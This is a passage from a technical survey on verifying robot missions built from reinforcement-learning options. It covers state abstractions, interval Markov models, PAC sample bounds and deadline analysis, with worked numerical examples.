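((1 − γ)ε_R + N·ε_T) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ − N·ε_T)).

With ten regions and γ = 0.99, the theorem applies only if ε_T is below 0.001. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 requires an ε_T of no more than about 5 × 10^-7, even if the rewards are identical. A difference of 0.19 between doors is far above both limits.

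The lower value matters more for verification than this bound on the loss, and it remains valid however large the gaps are. It would also hold for undiscounted probabilities, so it is a sound basis for a reach-avoid claim. Neary and colleagues rely on the same argument for their training targets.

Using the worst case can make estimates too pessimistic. In the table, it is correct for the east route but 0.18 too low for the west one, and the model checker still picks the wrong route. R-AVI also takes the minimum for each region separately, so the minimums can sum to less than 1. Suppose an option always succeeds. From one door it ends in region a with probability 0.6 and region b with probability 0.4, and from the other door these probabilities are swapped. Both minimums are 0.4, so they sum to only 0.8. An interval model avoids this loss because the probabilities chosen within its ranges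 must sum to 1. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) describes interval Markov chains as effective abstractions of stochastic systems.

The worst case is also hard to find. Jothimurugan and colleagues call the exact bounds intractable in continuous spaces and suggest approximating them by sampling. Sampling finds the worst of the states tried, which may not be the worst state in the region.

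### Making entry states more alike

Smaller regions make an option's outcome depend less on the exact state within the region. Jothimurugan and colleagues tested this in continuous mazes of 9 and 16 rooms with their practical algorithm, A-AVI. Doorway regions gave the highest reward. Regions that covered whole rooms did badly, probably because an option's results varied too much within them. Small squares at the room centres, which the robot doesn't have to pass through, did better than whole rooms, so small size mattered more than placing the regions at bottlenecks.

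A-AVI uses average probabilities but keeps updating them. It trains the options and estimates their outcomes for the current distribution of entry states, plans with those estimates, then runs the plan to find where the robot enters each region. In tests without the updates, performance was poor, and the robot often got stuck at walls on the edges of regions, in states that the original distribution rarely included.

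The updates make the prediction more accurate for the plan in use, but they don't guarantee a good plan. If R is a single region, both routes in the two-door example use the same estimate r for the final option. The planner compares 0.95r with 0.98r and chooses the east route whatever r is. After enough updates it correctly predicts 0.784 for that route, but it keeps choosing it even though the west route would give 0.941.

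Another approach is to train options to end in states from which later options are likely to succeed. *Hierarchical Representation Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (Steccanella, Totaro and Jonsson, 2021) adds a bonus to an option's reward equal to the share of the next four options that succeed. It doesn't use the value of the exact end state because each option's training would then depend on its neighbours' values, which depend on their own neighbours' values, and this could be as hard as solving the flat model.

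The bonus makes bad entry states rarer but doesn't limit how bad they are. An option is easier to verify if it brings every relevant variable into a narrow range. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, the coarse model then becomes a graph of options, but it no longer records exactly where in a coarse state the robot ends up. A robot that stops in the doorway and turns to a fixed heading before its option ends would meet this condition, though it would need a few extra steps.

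### Remembering the previous coarse state

In the two-door example, the west corridor always leads to the west door, so a coarse state that records both the current room and the previous corridor gives the correct row of the table, even if the team never identified the doors as the cause.

*Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2025) shows why memory can matter, using the example of a point that moves between 90 and 108 degrees around a circle at each step. From region A2 the point can sometimes move to A1, but not if it has just come from A1. A model whose transitions depend only on the current region gives the impossible path from A1 to A2 and straight back to A1 a positive probability.

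A model that remembers the last ℓ of n regions needs up to n^ℓ states. Banse and colleagues tested memories of one, two and three regions on a system divided into 25 regions, and longer memory improved accuracy at most time horizons. The model with a memory of three has 15,625 states and up to 390,625 transition probabilities, nearly four times the number of steps in the run used to estimate them. *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems via a Cantor-Kantorovich metric* (2024) instead adapts the memory to the system.

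The 2025 paper also bounds the total variation distance between the real system and the model, which can limit the error in the probability of being in an unsafe set. But the proof requires the system to approach a single long-run distribution. A robot that can stay forever in either G or X has more than one such distribution, so the bound doesn't apply to the usual reach-avoid model.

### Realizable abstractions

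Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, work out what one step of memory can guarantee. They divide the flat states into blocks. An option starts when the robot enters a block and ends as soon as it leaves. The coarse model is a second-order MDP, in which the probabilities of the next block depend on the previous block, the present block and the action. They leave out older blocks because these usually matter much less and including them would make the model much larger.

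An action in this model represents a target for an option: how likely and how soon it should take the robot to each neighbouring block, and how much reward it should collect on the way. For an option o that starts in flat state s, probability and time enter through the same discounted sum that Sutton and colleagues use for planning, taken here for each next block b':

D(b' | s, o) = Σ γ^k P(b', k | s, o), summed over k.

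The coarse model has its own discount factor γ̄, which is at most γ. It represents time spent in a block by letting the robot stay there for several coarse steps. If the robot stays with probability q and moves to b' with probability p at each step, the target for b' is γ̄p / (1 − γ̄q). The second-order version uses separate probabilities for the first step after entry.

A coarse action is (α, β)-realizable if one option satisfies both conditions below from every state in which the robot can enter from the given previous block:

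(1 − γ) · (target for b' − D(b' | s, o)) ≤ β, for every next block b'

(1 − γ) · (target reward − reward collected from s) ≤ α.

The abstraction is (α, β)-realizable if this holds for every action and every pair of previous and present blocks. Because of the factor 1 − γ, β is less strict than it looks. With γ = 0.99, a β of 0.01 allows D to fall short by 1, which is no restriction.

Remembering the previous block isn't always enough to determine an option's outcome. In an example from the paper with γ = 0.95, a robot can enter a block from the same neighbour at two places. It needs 11 steps to reach the exit from one and 21 from the other, so D is 0.57 or 0.34. A target of 0.6 is nearly right for the first entrance but far too high for the second. Remembering the neighbour doesn't distinguish the two entrances, so the modeller has to divide the blocks differently.

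Realizability alone also allows useless models, since any option meets a target of zero. Cipollone and colleagues therefore add a second condition, admissibility, which requires that for every option in the flat model, some coarse action has targets at least as high as that option achieves from any entry state. The coarse model then never underestimates the best policy.

Corollary 3 combines the conditions. If an abstraction with N blocks is admissible and (α, β)-realizable, the options that realize its best policy lose at most

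ε = (α(1 − γ̄) + βN) / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄))

compared with the best policy in the flat model. The number of flat states doesn't appear, and the loss is zero if every option meets its targets exactly. Otherwise the bound grows quickly. With ten blocks, γ = 0.99, γ̄ = 0.9 and α = 0, a guaranteed loss of 0.05 needs β = 5 × 10^-8, so D can miss its target by only five in a million.

### When the horizon gets shorter

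With a lower γ̄, the planner has to look fewer steps ahead. Cipollone and colleagues prove that in an admissible abstraction, γ̄ must be at least the average of γ^k for each option and entry state, where k is the number of steps the option spends in its block. If every option takes at least 20 steps and γ = 0.99, γ̄ could be as low as 0.82, which would cut the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ̄), from 100 to about 5.5. γ̄ can be this low only if rewards are also sparse. If the robot can collect the maximum reward at every step, γ̄ must equal γ.

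This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the admissible options include useless ones. In a deterministic grid with two-way doors, a robot that has just entered a room can step back out. That option lasts one step, so γ̄ has to equal γ and the horizon doesn't shrink, even if every useful option takes 20 steps.

### Learning options that meet their targets

The researchers' algorithm, RARL, starts with a simulator and a coarse model whose transition targets are achievable but whose rewards may be too high. It repeats these steps:

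1. Find the best policy in the coarse model by value iteration.
2. When the robot enters a block, run the option for the chosen action if one already exists.
3. Otherwise, let a learning algorithm control the robot inside the block. It maximises the reward collected there, subject to a minimum for D for each next block.
4. When the learner has found an option, lower the reward in the coarse model if the option earns clearly less than its target, and plan again.

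High initial rewards encourage the robot to try actions for which it has no option yet. With probability at least 1 − δ, RARL's policy is nearly optimal in all but a limited number of episodes, with a loss of at most the bound in Corollary 3 plus a term that the user can reduce by allowing more exceptions. The number of exceptions grows polynomially with the number of blocks and actions, and in proportion to the number of episodes the learner needs for one option. Blocks with the same dynamics can share data and options.

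The paper reports no experiments, and its guarantee has a gap that matters for safety. RARL's options meet their targets on average over the states where the robot currently enters, but not from every entry state. The proof assumes that old options still meet their targets after new ones change where the robot enters. The same problem arises when entrance distributions are recorded under a random planner.

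### Which parts support a safety claim

These results all concern discounted value, but some also apply to undiscounted probabilities. Discounting can only lower a probability, so a lower bound on D that holds from every entry state is also a lower bound on the probability of reaching b', whatever option came before.

Realizability doesn't directly limit the probability of entering an unsafe block. The modeller can only bound it by subtracting the guaranteed minimums for the safe blocks from 1. For an option that always takes 20 steps, D is at most 0.82 with γ = 0.99, so the bound on the crash probability is at least 0.18 even if the option never crashes. An upper limit on the undiscounted probability of entering an unsafe state would avoid this. The learner in RARL already handles constraints, so adding this one would be a natural extension.

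A safety claim does not require admissibility, because admissibility concerns how good the best policy is. A verifier needs the pair of previous and present blocks, with a range of undiscounted probabilities that covers every entry state for that pair. In the two-door example, this gives separate values of 0.99 and 0.80 instead of a single range from 0.80 to 0.99.

The error also has a bound without discounting. Suppose that, whatever has happened before, the real distribution of each option's outcome is within total variation distance η of the model's. The real mission and the model then diverge with probability at most η at each option, so over n options the predicted probability is wrong by at most nη. For ten options and η = 0.001, that is 0.01. In the two-door example, only the option inside R has an outcome distribution that differs from the model's, by 0.095, and both predictions based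 on the average are wrong by slightly less than this.

### Causes that persist from one option to the next

Knowing the exact entry state is not enough if something outside the model stays the same from one option to the next. In the running example, suppose a trolley blocks the corridor in 8% of missions and doesn't move. "Direct" returns the robot to A only when the trolley is there, and "detour" avoids it. The table is still correct for the first attempt, and A is a single flat position.

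A second attempt always fails with the trolley there, but the model gives it a 0.90 probability of success. Always picking "direct" therefore reaches G with probability 0.90, not 0.978. With a deadline of 15 steps, "direct" is the best choice under the model, with a predicted probability of 0.972. Its real probability is 0.90, and "detour" would have given 0.95.

Retrying makes the model too optimistic here. It is too pessimistic when every option has to succeed and the same cause helps or harms them all, as with the two corridors that are always blocked at the same times.

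Traffic can make a deadline prediction wrong even when every option succeeds. Suppose a mission has ten crossings, each taking 8 steps on quiet days and 12 on busy ones, and half of all days are busy. A model that draws each duration independently gives a probability of 0.945 that the mission finishes within 110 steps. But the mission actually takes 80 steps on quiet days and 120 on busy ones, so it meets the deadline half the time.

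The direct remedy is to add the cause to the coarse state. A variable for quiet or busy days, drawn once at the start, makes the traffic example exact and at most doubles the number of states. A battery has many levels, so the modeller may want to group them, but each group again merges states that may have different outcomes. If less charge never helps, rounding the level down after every option gives a lower bound on the probability of success. The bound can be very pessimistic. If a group covers ten levels and an option uses three, the modelled battery loses a whole group each time and drains from full in about ten options, while the real one lasts for 33.

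If the robot can't observe the added variable, `Pmax` is too high. In the trolley example with 15 steps, a policy that knows whether the trolley is there succeeds with probability 0.976, while a robot that has to guess succeeds with probability at most 0.95. PRISM's partially observable models can hide the variable from the policy. `Pmin` is safe without this precaution, because giving the policy extra information can't raise the minimum probability of success.

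Memory can sometimes replace the missing variable. A coarse state for "back at A after trying direct" would record that "direct" no longer works. But if the robot then tries "detour" and returns to A again, a state with only one step of memory no longer records that "direct" failed. Banse and colleagues recommend memory for partly observed systems for the same reason, and note that such systems can be modelled as partially observable MDPs.

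Gradual drift, such as a wheel wearing down, has no obvious list of states. An interval model can cover it if the ranges include the probabilities under every condition the robot may meet, not just the averages, because the worst-case analysis lets the values change within those ranges at each option. For "direct", the probability of success would range from 0 with the trolley to 0.978 without it, so the guaranteed probability would be 0.

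### Testing for dependence

To check whether an option's outcome depends on more than the coarse state, a team can group the option's logged runs by the preceding option and compare how often the outcome occurs in each group. With 50 runs per group, a difference between outcome probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80 is easy to see. Detecting a difference between 0.999 and 0.99 takes roughly 1,000 runs per group.

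To detect persistent causes, the team can compare an option's success rate after an earlier success with its rate after an earlier failure, and check whether slow options tend to follow slow ones. In the trolley example, the second attempt at "direct" never succeeds, so ten missions with a second attempt would be enough to reject the model's success probability of 0.90. Only 8% of missions include a second attempt, so the team would need to run about 125 missions to get ten.

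These comparisons need runs of several options in sequence. If the team resets the simulator to a fresh random state before each option, the trolley and the traffic change every time and the data won't show the dependence. Resetting only between missions keeps the missions independent and preserves the conditions that carry over from one option to the next.

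## What errors in estimated outcomes and durations do to the verdict

Even if an option's outcome and duration depend only on the coarse state and the option, the model can still be wrong because its probabilities are estimated from a limited number of runs. A model checker treats these estimates as exact, and small errors in them can add up over a mission.

### How errors add up over a mission

Fix a policy over options. Let P(s' | s) be the real outcome distribution of the option that this policy picks in s, and let x(s) be the resulting probability of reaching the target safely. P̂ and x̂ are the same quantities in the estimated model. Both probabilities satisfy the usual equation, x(s) = Σ P(s' | s) · x(s'), and subtracting one version from the other gives

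x̂(s) − x(s) = Σ [P̂(s' | s) − P(s' | s)] · x̂(s') + Σ P(s' | s) · [x̂(s') − x(s')].

The first sum is the error from this option call. The second is the average error that remains after it, and we can apply the same equation to that. Repeating this until the mission ends turns the total error into a sum of first terms, one for each call. Since x̂ lies between 0 and 1, each of these terms is at most η, the largest total variation distance between any option's real and estimated outcome distributions. So

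|x̂ − x| ≤ N · η,

where N is the expected number of option calls in a mission. For exactly n calls, this is the bound nη given earlier. The argument also works with the two models swapped, so N can come from the estimated model, where a model checker can compute it by giving each call a reward of 1.

For example, suppose a team estimates the outcome probabilities of "direct" as 0.89, 0.08 and 0.03 instead of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.01. Repeating "direct" takes 1.087 attempts on average, so the error in the computed probability is at most 0.0109. The model gives 0.967 instead of 0.978, so the error equals this bound. If the requirement is at least 0.97, the model checker rejects a policy that meets it.

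If N · η is at most ε for every policy, the highest probability over all policies is also wrong by at most ε. The policy that is best in the model may be up to 2ε worse than the true best policy, because the model's probability can be up to ε too high for the first and up to ε too low for the second.

### How many runs an estimate takes

By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one success probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ takes

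ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this is 18,445 runs. If a mission calls such options ten times, the error in its success probability can reach 0.1, which is useless for showing that the mission fails with probability below 0.001. Reducing the total error to 0.001 would take about 184 million runs per option.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than necessary for options that nearly always succeed, because it doesn't account for how little their results vary. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution. It needs at most 9,701 runs for an error of 0.01, and far fewer when the probability is close to 0 or 1. If an option crashes in 24 of 24,000 runs, the interval for its crash probability is about 0.0006 to 0.0015. Hoeffding's inequality would need 7.4 million runs to get within 0.0005.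 Even with the Clopper-Pearson interval, the probability of at least one crash in ten calls to this option could be 0.015.

Errors partly cancel if the robot's ten calls are to ten different options, each tested in separate runs. With 18,445 runs of each option, the sum of the ten errors is below 0.032 with 95% confidence. The errors do not cancel when the robot calls the same option ten times, because the same error recurs at every call.

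### Outcomes that never occurred

The most dangerous error is to assign probability zero to an outcome that can happen. Test runs of "detour" can easily miss its rare crashes, and a table built from the observed frequencies would then put its crash risk at zero, however often the robot repeated it.

Without a time limit, a small error in an estimated outcome probability can completely change the verdict. Suppose a robot repeats a patrol option forever. If the option never leads to a crash, the robot stays safe with probability 1, but if each run has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, the robot eventually crashes with probability 1. N is infinite here, so the error bound is useless however small η is.

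Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, make the same point with a coin. If heads has any chance of coming up, someone who keeps tossing will eventually get it, but no finite run of tails can prove that the chance is zero. They conclude that PAC guarantees for reachability without a time limit are generally impossible unless the team knows which transitions can occur or knows a positive lower bound on the nonzero probabilities.

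In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) present what they call the first practical algorithm of this kind for MDPs. It requires a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, which is hard to justify for options. Even if every possible single step has probability at least 0.1, an outcome that requires 20 particular steps in a row may have a probability as low as 10^-20.

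It is usually easier to list every state in which an option could end, for example from a map. A listed outcome that hasn't occurred then gets a range of probabilities instead of zero. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of a die thrown five times. By Hoeffding's inequality at 90% confidence, a face that didn't come up could still have a probability as high as 0.55.

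The list of outcomes may itself be incomplete. For missions of limited length, the modeller can add an outcome called "elsewhere" and treat it as unsafe. If k runs all end in listed states, the probability of "elsewhere" is below about 3/k with 95% confidence. With 3,000 runs per option, ten calls add about 0.01 to the worst-case probability of failure. That is ten times a limit of 0.001, but the runs do not support a smaller figure.

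### From confidence intervals to an interval model

An interval model gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single estimate. Kueffner and colleagues describe the usual method as a loop:

1. Run the system and count how often each transition occurs.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for each transition probability.
3. Compute the lowest and highest value that the intervals allow, and collect more data if they are too far apart.

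The team divides δ among the intervals so that all of them are correct at once with confidence 1 − δ. The running example has two options with three outcomes each, so at 95% confidence each interval may be wrong with probability 0.05/6. The number of runs that Hoeffding's inequality requires depends on δ only through a logarithm, so covering 2,000 transitions instead of one takes about three times as many runs per option.

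The guaranteed probability of success then satisfies

x(s) = max over o of [ min over p of Σ p(s') · x(s') ], summed over next states s',

where p ranges over all distributions that fit within the intervals for option o. The inner minimum is easy to compute. Give every outcome the lowest probability in its interval, then hand out the remaining probability, starting with the worst outcome and filling each one up to its limit.

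Suppose the team runs each option 1,000 times and happens to observe exactly the true frequencies. Hoeffding's inequality then gives these intervals for "detour":

| Outcome | Observed | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.950 | 0.898 to 1 | 0.898 |
| A | 0.049 | 0 to 0.101 | 0.049 |
| X | 0.001 | 0 to 0.053 | 0.053 |

In the worst case, repeating "detour" succeeds with probability 0.898/0.951 = 0.944. "Direct" does worse, so 0.944 is the best guarantee, although the true probability is 0.999. Clopper-Pearson intervals give a guarantee of 0.992 from the same 2,000 runs. Whether a requirement of 0.97 passes therefore depends on which statistical method the team uses.

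If the intervals are correct, the worst case for a policy is a lower bound on its real performance, as *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) explains. A model with single estimates has no such guarantee. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compared shields built from the two kinds of model. Shields based on single estimates could violate the safety requirement, while those based on PAC intervals satisfied it and allowed higher rewards as the number of samples grew.

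*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares single estimates, PAC intervals, and intervals adjusted according to whether new data agree with them. All three approach the true probabilities with unlimited data, but only the PAC intervals have a guarantee with finite data.

### Why the worst case can be very loose

The worst-case calculation assumes that every estimate is wrong in the most harmful direction. This is extremely unlikely if the team measured ten options separately, but the calculation does not account for that.

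A worst-case analysis can combine probabilities that contradict each other. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe the worst case as a game against an adversary who picks the probabilities again after every step. Suppose an option turns left with a fixed but unknown probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, and a mission that calls it twice succeeds only if it turns left and then right. Because p is the same in both calls, the probability of success is p(1 − p), which is at least 0.24. The adversary can use p = 0.4 for the first call and p = 0.6 for the second, so the left turn and the right turn each have probability 0.4 and the mission succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

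Intervals that include zero cause a more extreme loss. Suppose a sticky door opens in 1% of attempts and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. A robot that keeps trying will get through eventually. But if the first 100 attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.37, the interval for the door's opening probability starts at zero. The adversary can then keep the door shut forever, so the guaranteed probability of getting through is 0. If the team knows that the door can open, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* allows the team to replace the zero with a very small positive number. The guaranteed probability then rises to 1, however small that number is.

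*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the same distinction matters for more complex temporal properties. If every transition's probability interval either excludes zero or contains only zero, checking the model reduces to ordinary MDP analysis. Otherwise the adversary can decide which transitions exist, and the check needs a more restricted kind of automaton whose choices can be resolved as the run unfolds.

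A team can bound the total distance between the real and estimated distributions instead of using a separate interval for each probability. This takes into account that the probabilities must sum to 1. But Meggendorfer and colleagues note that this method scales poorly with the number of outcomes, a problem that recurs below, where durations multiply that number.

### Checking again as data arrive

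The loop above stops once the result is precise enough, a practice Budde and colleagues warn against in whole-run testing. Kueffner and colleagues found this flaw in most earlier work, including published proofs. They prove that, for all the usual kinds of interval, a program that never stopped would be certain to produce a wrong interval eventually under some transition probabilities.

One remedy is to divide δ among the checks. If check i gets a share of 6/(π²i²), the shares sum to 1, so the team can keep checking forever. Kueffner and colleagues prefer confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold for every number of runs at once and exploit the overlap between the data used in successive checks.

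For each option, their best method finds the lowest average value of x(s') among the outcome distributions that the data can't rule out, instead of estimating the transition probabilities one by one. The program also collects data mainly on the choices that currently look best, so it wastes few runs on options that a good policy would never use.

On benchmark models, the new method needed on average 50 times fewer samples than a corrected version of Ashok and colleagues' 2019 algorithm. The tests assume that the possible transitions are known and that the program can restart the system at any time, which is hard with a real robot.

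### Replacing durations by their means

Deadlines add a second source of error when a model stores only each option's mean duration, which is 4.44 steps for "direct" and 12.39 for "detour". With a deadline of 13 steps, this model allows two attempts at "direct", which would end after 8.88 steps, and gives it a success probability of 0.972. "Detour" gets 0.95, so the model checker picks "direct".

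In reality, there is no time for a second attempt, so the chosen policy succeeds with probability 0.90, while "detour" would have succeeded with probability 0.95. The model can also underestimate the probability of success. With a deadline of 4 steps, arrival is impossible in the model because 4.44 steps exceeds the deadline, but "direct" actually succeeds with probability 0.90.

For planning with discounted rewards, the mean works much better. In *The Expected-Length Model of Options* (2019), Abel, Winder and colleagues propose replacing the discounted sum Σ γ^k P(s', k | s, o) with

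γ^μ · P(s' | s, o),

where μ is the option's mean duration. With γ = 0.99, this gives discounted values of 0.932 for "direct" and 0.877 for "detour", the same as the exact calculation to three decimals. A delay of a few steps changes a discounted value only slightly, but it can decide whether the robot meets a deadline.

The simpler model also has far fewer numbers to learn. With γ = 0.99, Abel and colleagues count two for each pair of start and end states, compared with about 100 for the full model when it is cut off after 100 steps. They tested both models on four tasks, including the four rooms and a room with a narrow bridge between pits. The simpler model performed about as well as the full one and sometimes needed fewer samples, especially when options contained other options. The tests measured discounted reward and did not cover deadlines.

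Abel and colleagues also bound the difference in value between the two models. The bound is tightest when an option lasts long and its duration varies little. The proof requires every option to have some chance of ending in every state. This excludes the hallway options in the four rooms, because they never end inside the room.

They illustrate the lost information with an option that lasts about five steps on average. Half its runs take two steps, and the rest go through three states where the robot is often delayed. If the deadline is six steps, a model that uses only the mean duration would predict that the robot always arrives in time. With the delay probability from their example, the actual probability of arriving in time is about 0.66.

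| Query | Is the mean duration enough? |
|---|---|
| Reach-avoid probability | No duration needed |
| Expected time | Yes, exactly |
| Long-run average reward | Yes, exactly |
| Discounted value | Approximately, if durations vary little |
| Deadline property | Only for a crude bound |

The third row comes from Fruit and Lazaric, whose equation for the best long-run average reward uses only the means of the durations. The crude bound in the last row is Markov's inequality, which says that the probability of taking more than t steps is at most the expected time divided by t. Repeating "direct" ends in G or X after about 4.8 steps on average, so the probability that the robot is still under way after 100 steps is at most 0.048. The bound is valid but far too high, because the robot would have to return to A at least ten times in a row to be under way that long.

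In some models, the same simplification is implicit in the distribution chosen for a delay. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents software that combines several linked models and estimates their parameters from data. In one example, a robotic arm has 90 seconds to pick up a coat. The model uses an exponential delay, whose only parameter is a rate, the inverse of the mean. If the real attempts all take about the same time, the calculated probability of meeting the deadline can be as far off as it was in the exponential version of "detour".

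Even the mean can be hard to estimate. Suppose one run in 10,000 gets stuck for a million steps. These runs add 100 steps to the mean, but a test of 1,000 runs includes none of them with probability 0.90. Budde and colleagues explain that without a limit on the possible values, no method can guarantee the accuracy of a mean estimated from samples alone. A time-out sets such a limit. The probability of arriving within 30 steps doesn't have this problem, because a stuck run counts as one late arrival however long it lasts.

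### Learning the cumulative curve

The opposite extreme is to estimate the whole joint distribution of outcome and duration. A total variation distance of at most 0.01 means that the estimate is accurate to within 0.01 for every set of outcome-duration pairs. With 100 pairs, there are 2^100 such sets. If R is the number of sets that have to be accurate at once, leaving out complements, the number of runs required is

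ln(2R/δ) / (2ε²).

For R = 1 this is the earlier 18,445. For every set of the 100 pairs it is about 360,000.

A deadline check doesn't need all these sets. Let F(s', k) be the probability that the option ends in s' within k steps. As a function of k, this is the cumulative curve for s'. In the deadline recursion, the contribution of s' to the probability of success is

Σ P(s', k | s, o) · V(s', t − k), summed over k ≤ t.

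V(s', u) never falls as the remaining time u grows, because a robot with more time can always behave as if it had less. P(s', k | s, o) is the amount by which the curve rises at k, so we can rewrite the sum as

Σ F(s', k) · [ V(s', t − k) − V(s', t − k − 1) ], summed over k ≤ t,

where V counts as 0 for negative times. Each bracket is the benefit of having one more step left. None of the brackets is negative, and together they add up to at most 1. If the estimated curve is within ε of the real one everywhere, the contribution is therefore wrong by at most ε.

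In the running example with 13 steps, the important point on the curve for A is k = 9, because a robot that returns by then has the four steps it needs for another attempt. The real value of F(A, 9) is 0, but using mean durations gives 0.08. Multiplying 0.08 by the 0.90 chance of success on the second attempt gives 0.072, which is exactly how much the model overestimates "direct".

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which Budde and colleagues recommend for a fixed number of runs, bounds the error of a whole cumulative curve. Getting every point within 0.01 takes 18,445 runs, the same number as for a single probability, however many durations are possible. Runs that end in another state count as never arriving in s'.

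The simplest way to handle several outcomes is to add their errors. If an option can end in m states from which the robot can still succeed, and each curve is within ε, the total error for one call is at most mε. Unsafe states and permanent failures add no error, since V is 0 there. But the number of runs needed grows quickly with m. To keep the total below 0.01 with five outcomes, each curve has to be within 0.002, which takes about 660,000 runs, more than learning the whole joint distribution would take.

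Considering the outcomes together avoids this. Because V never rises with the time an option takes, the estimates only need to be accurate for events such as "in G within 12 steps or back at A within 9", with one cut-off for each outcome. With 20 possible durations there are 21 possible cut-offs, counting the one that excludes every run, so five outcomes give 21^5, or about four million events, far fewer than 2^100. The formula above then gives about 95,000 runs.

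| 100 pairs, as outcomes × durations | Adding the errors of the curves | All cut-offs together | Whole joint distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 360,000 |
| 2 × 50 | 88,000 | 58,000 | 360,000 |
| 5 × 20 | 660,000 | 95,000 | 360,000 |
| 10 × 10 | 3,000,000 | 140,000 | 360,000 |

All these figures are for a total error of 0.01 per call at 95% confidence. The saving is greatest for options with few outcomes and many durations, which are common when a robot drives through doorways. The errors add up over the calls the robot makes before the deadline, as they do for reach-avoid probabilities.

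If an option has one successful outcome, the modeller can also use its curve to compute a lower bound on the success probability. The modeller subtracts ε from the curve at every point, down to a minimum of 0. This removes the fastest runs, and the modeller assigns their probability to failure. With 95% confidence, the real option is at least as likely as the modified option to finish within any given time, so the true success probability is at least the computed one.

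### When an option changes

All these guarantees assume that the option stays the same while the team collects data. Retraining replaces its internal policy, so its outcomes and durations may follow a different distribution. Suppose an option fails in 1% of 10,000 runs before retraining and 5% of 1,000 runs afterward. Pooling the data gives a failure rate of 1.4% and, by Hoeffding's inequality, an upper limit of 2.7%, but the retrained option's true rate is probably close to 5%. Kueffner and colleagues leave time-varying probabilities to future work.

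The other options' estimates remain valid if they were made separately for each entry state. Records of single steps also remain valid, because retraining changes which actions the robot picks but not their effects.

If the policies are deterministic, a team can find out how much of the old data still applies without moving the robot. The team runs the new policy on the states logged in the old runs and counts the runs in which it picks a different action from the old policy at least once. A run with no disagreement is exactly as likely under the new policy as under the old one. If 2% of the old runs contain a disagreement, the new joint distribution is within a total variation distance of about 0.02 of the old one, plus the sampling error in the 2%. This margin is too large for an option that fails once in a thousand runs, so the team has to test that option again.

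Retraining until a version passes also weakens the guarantee. If a team tests each version at 95% confidence, an unacceptable version has up to a 5% chance of passing. After 20 unacceptable versions, the chance that at least one has passed can be as high as 64%. The team can prevent this by dividing δ among the versions, as it does among repeated checks. Showing that the tenth version fails with probability below 0.001 then takes 8,095 runs without a failure instead of 2,995.
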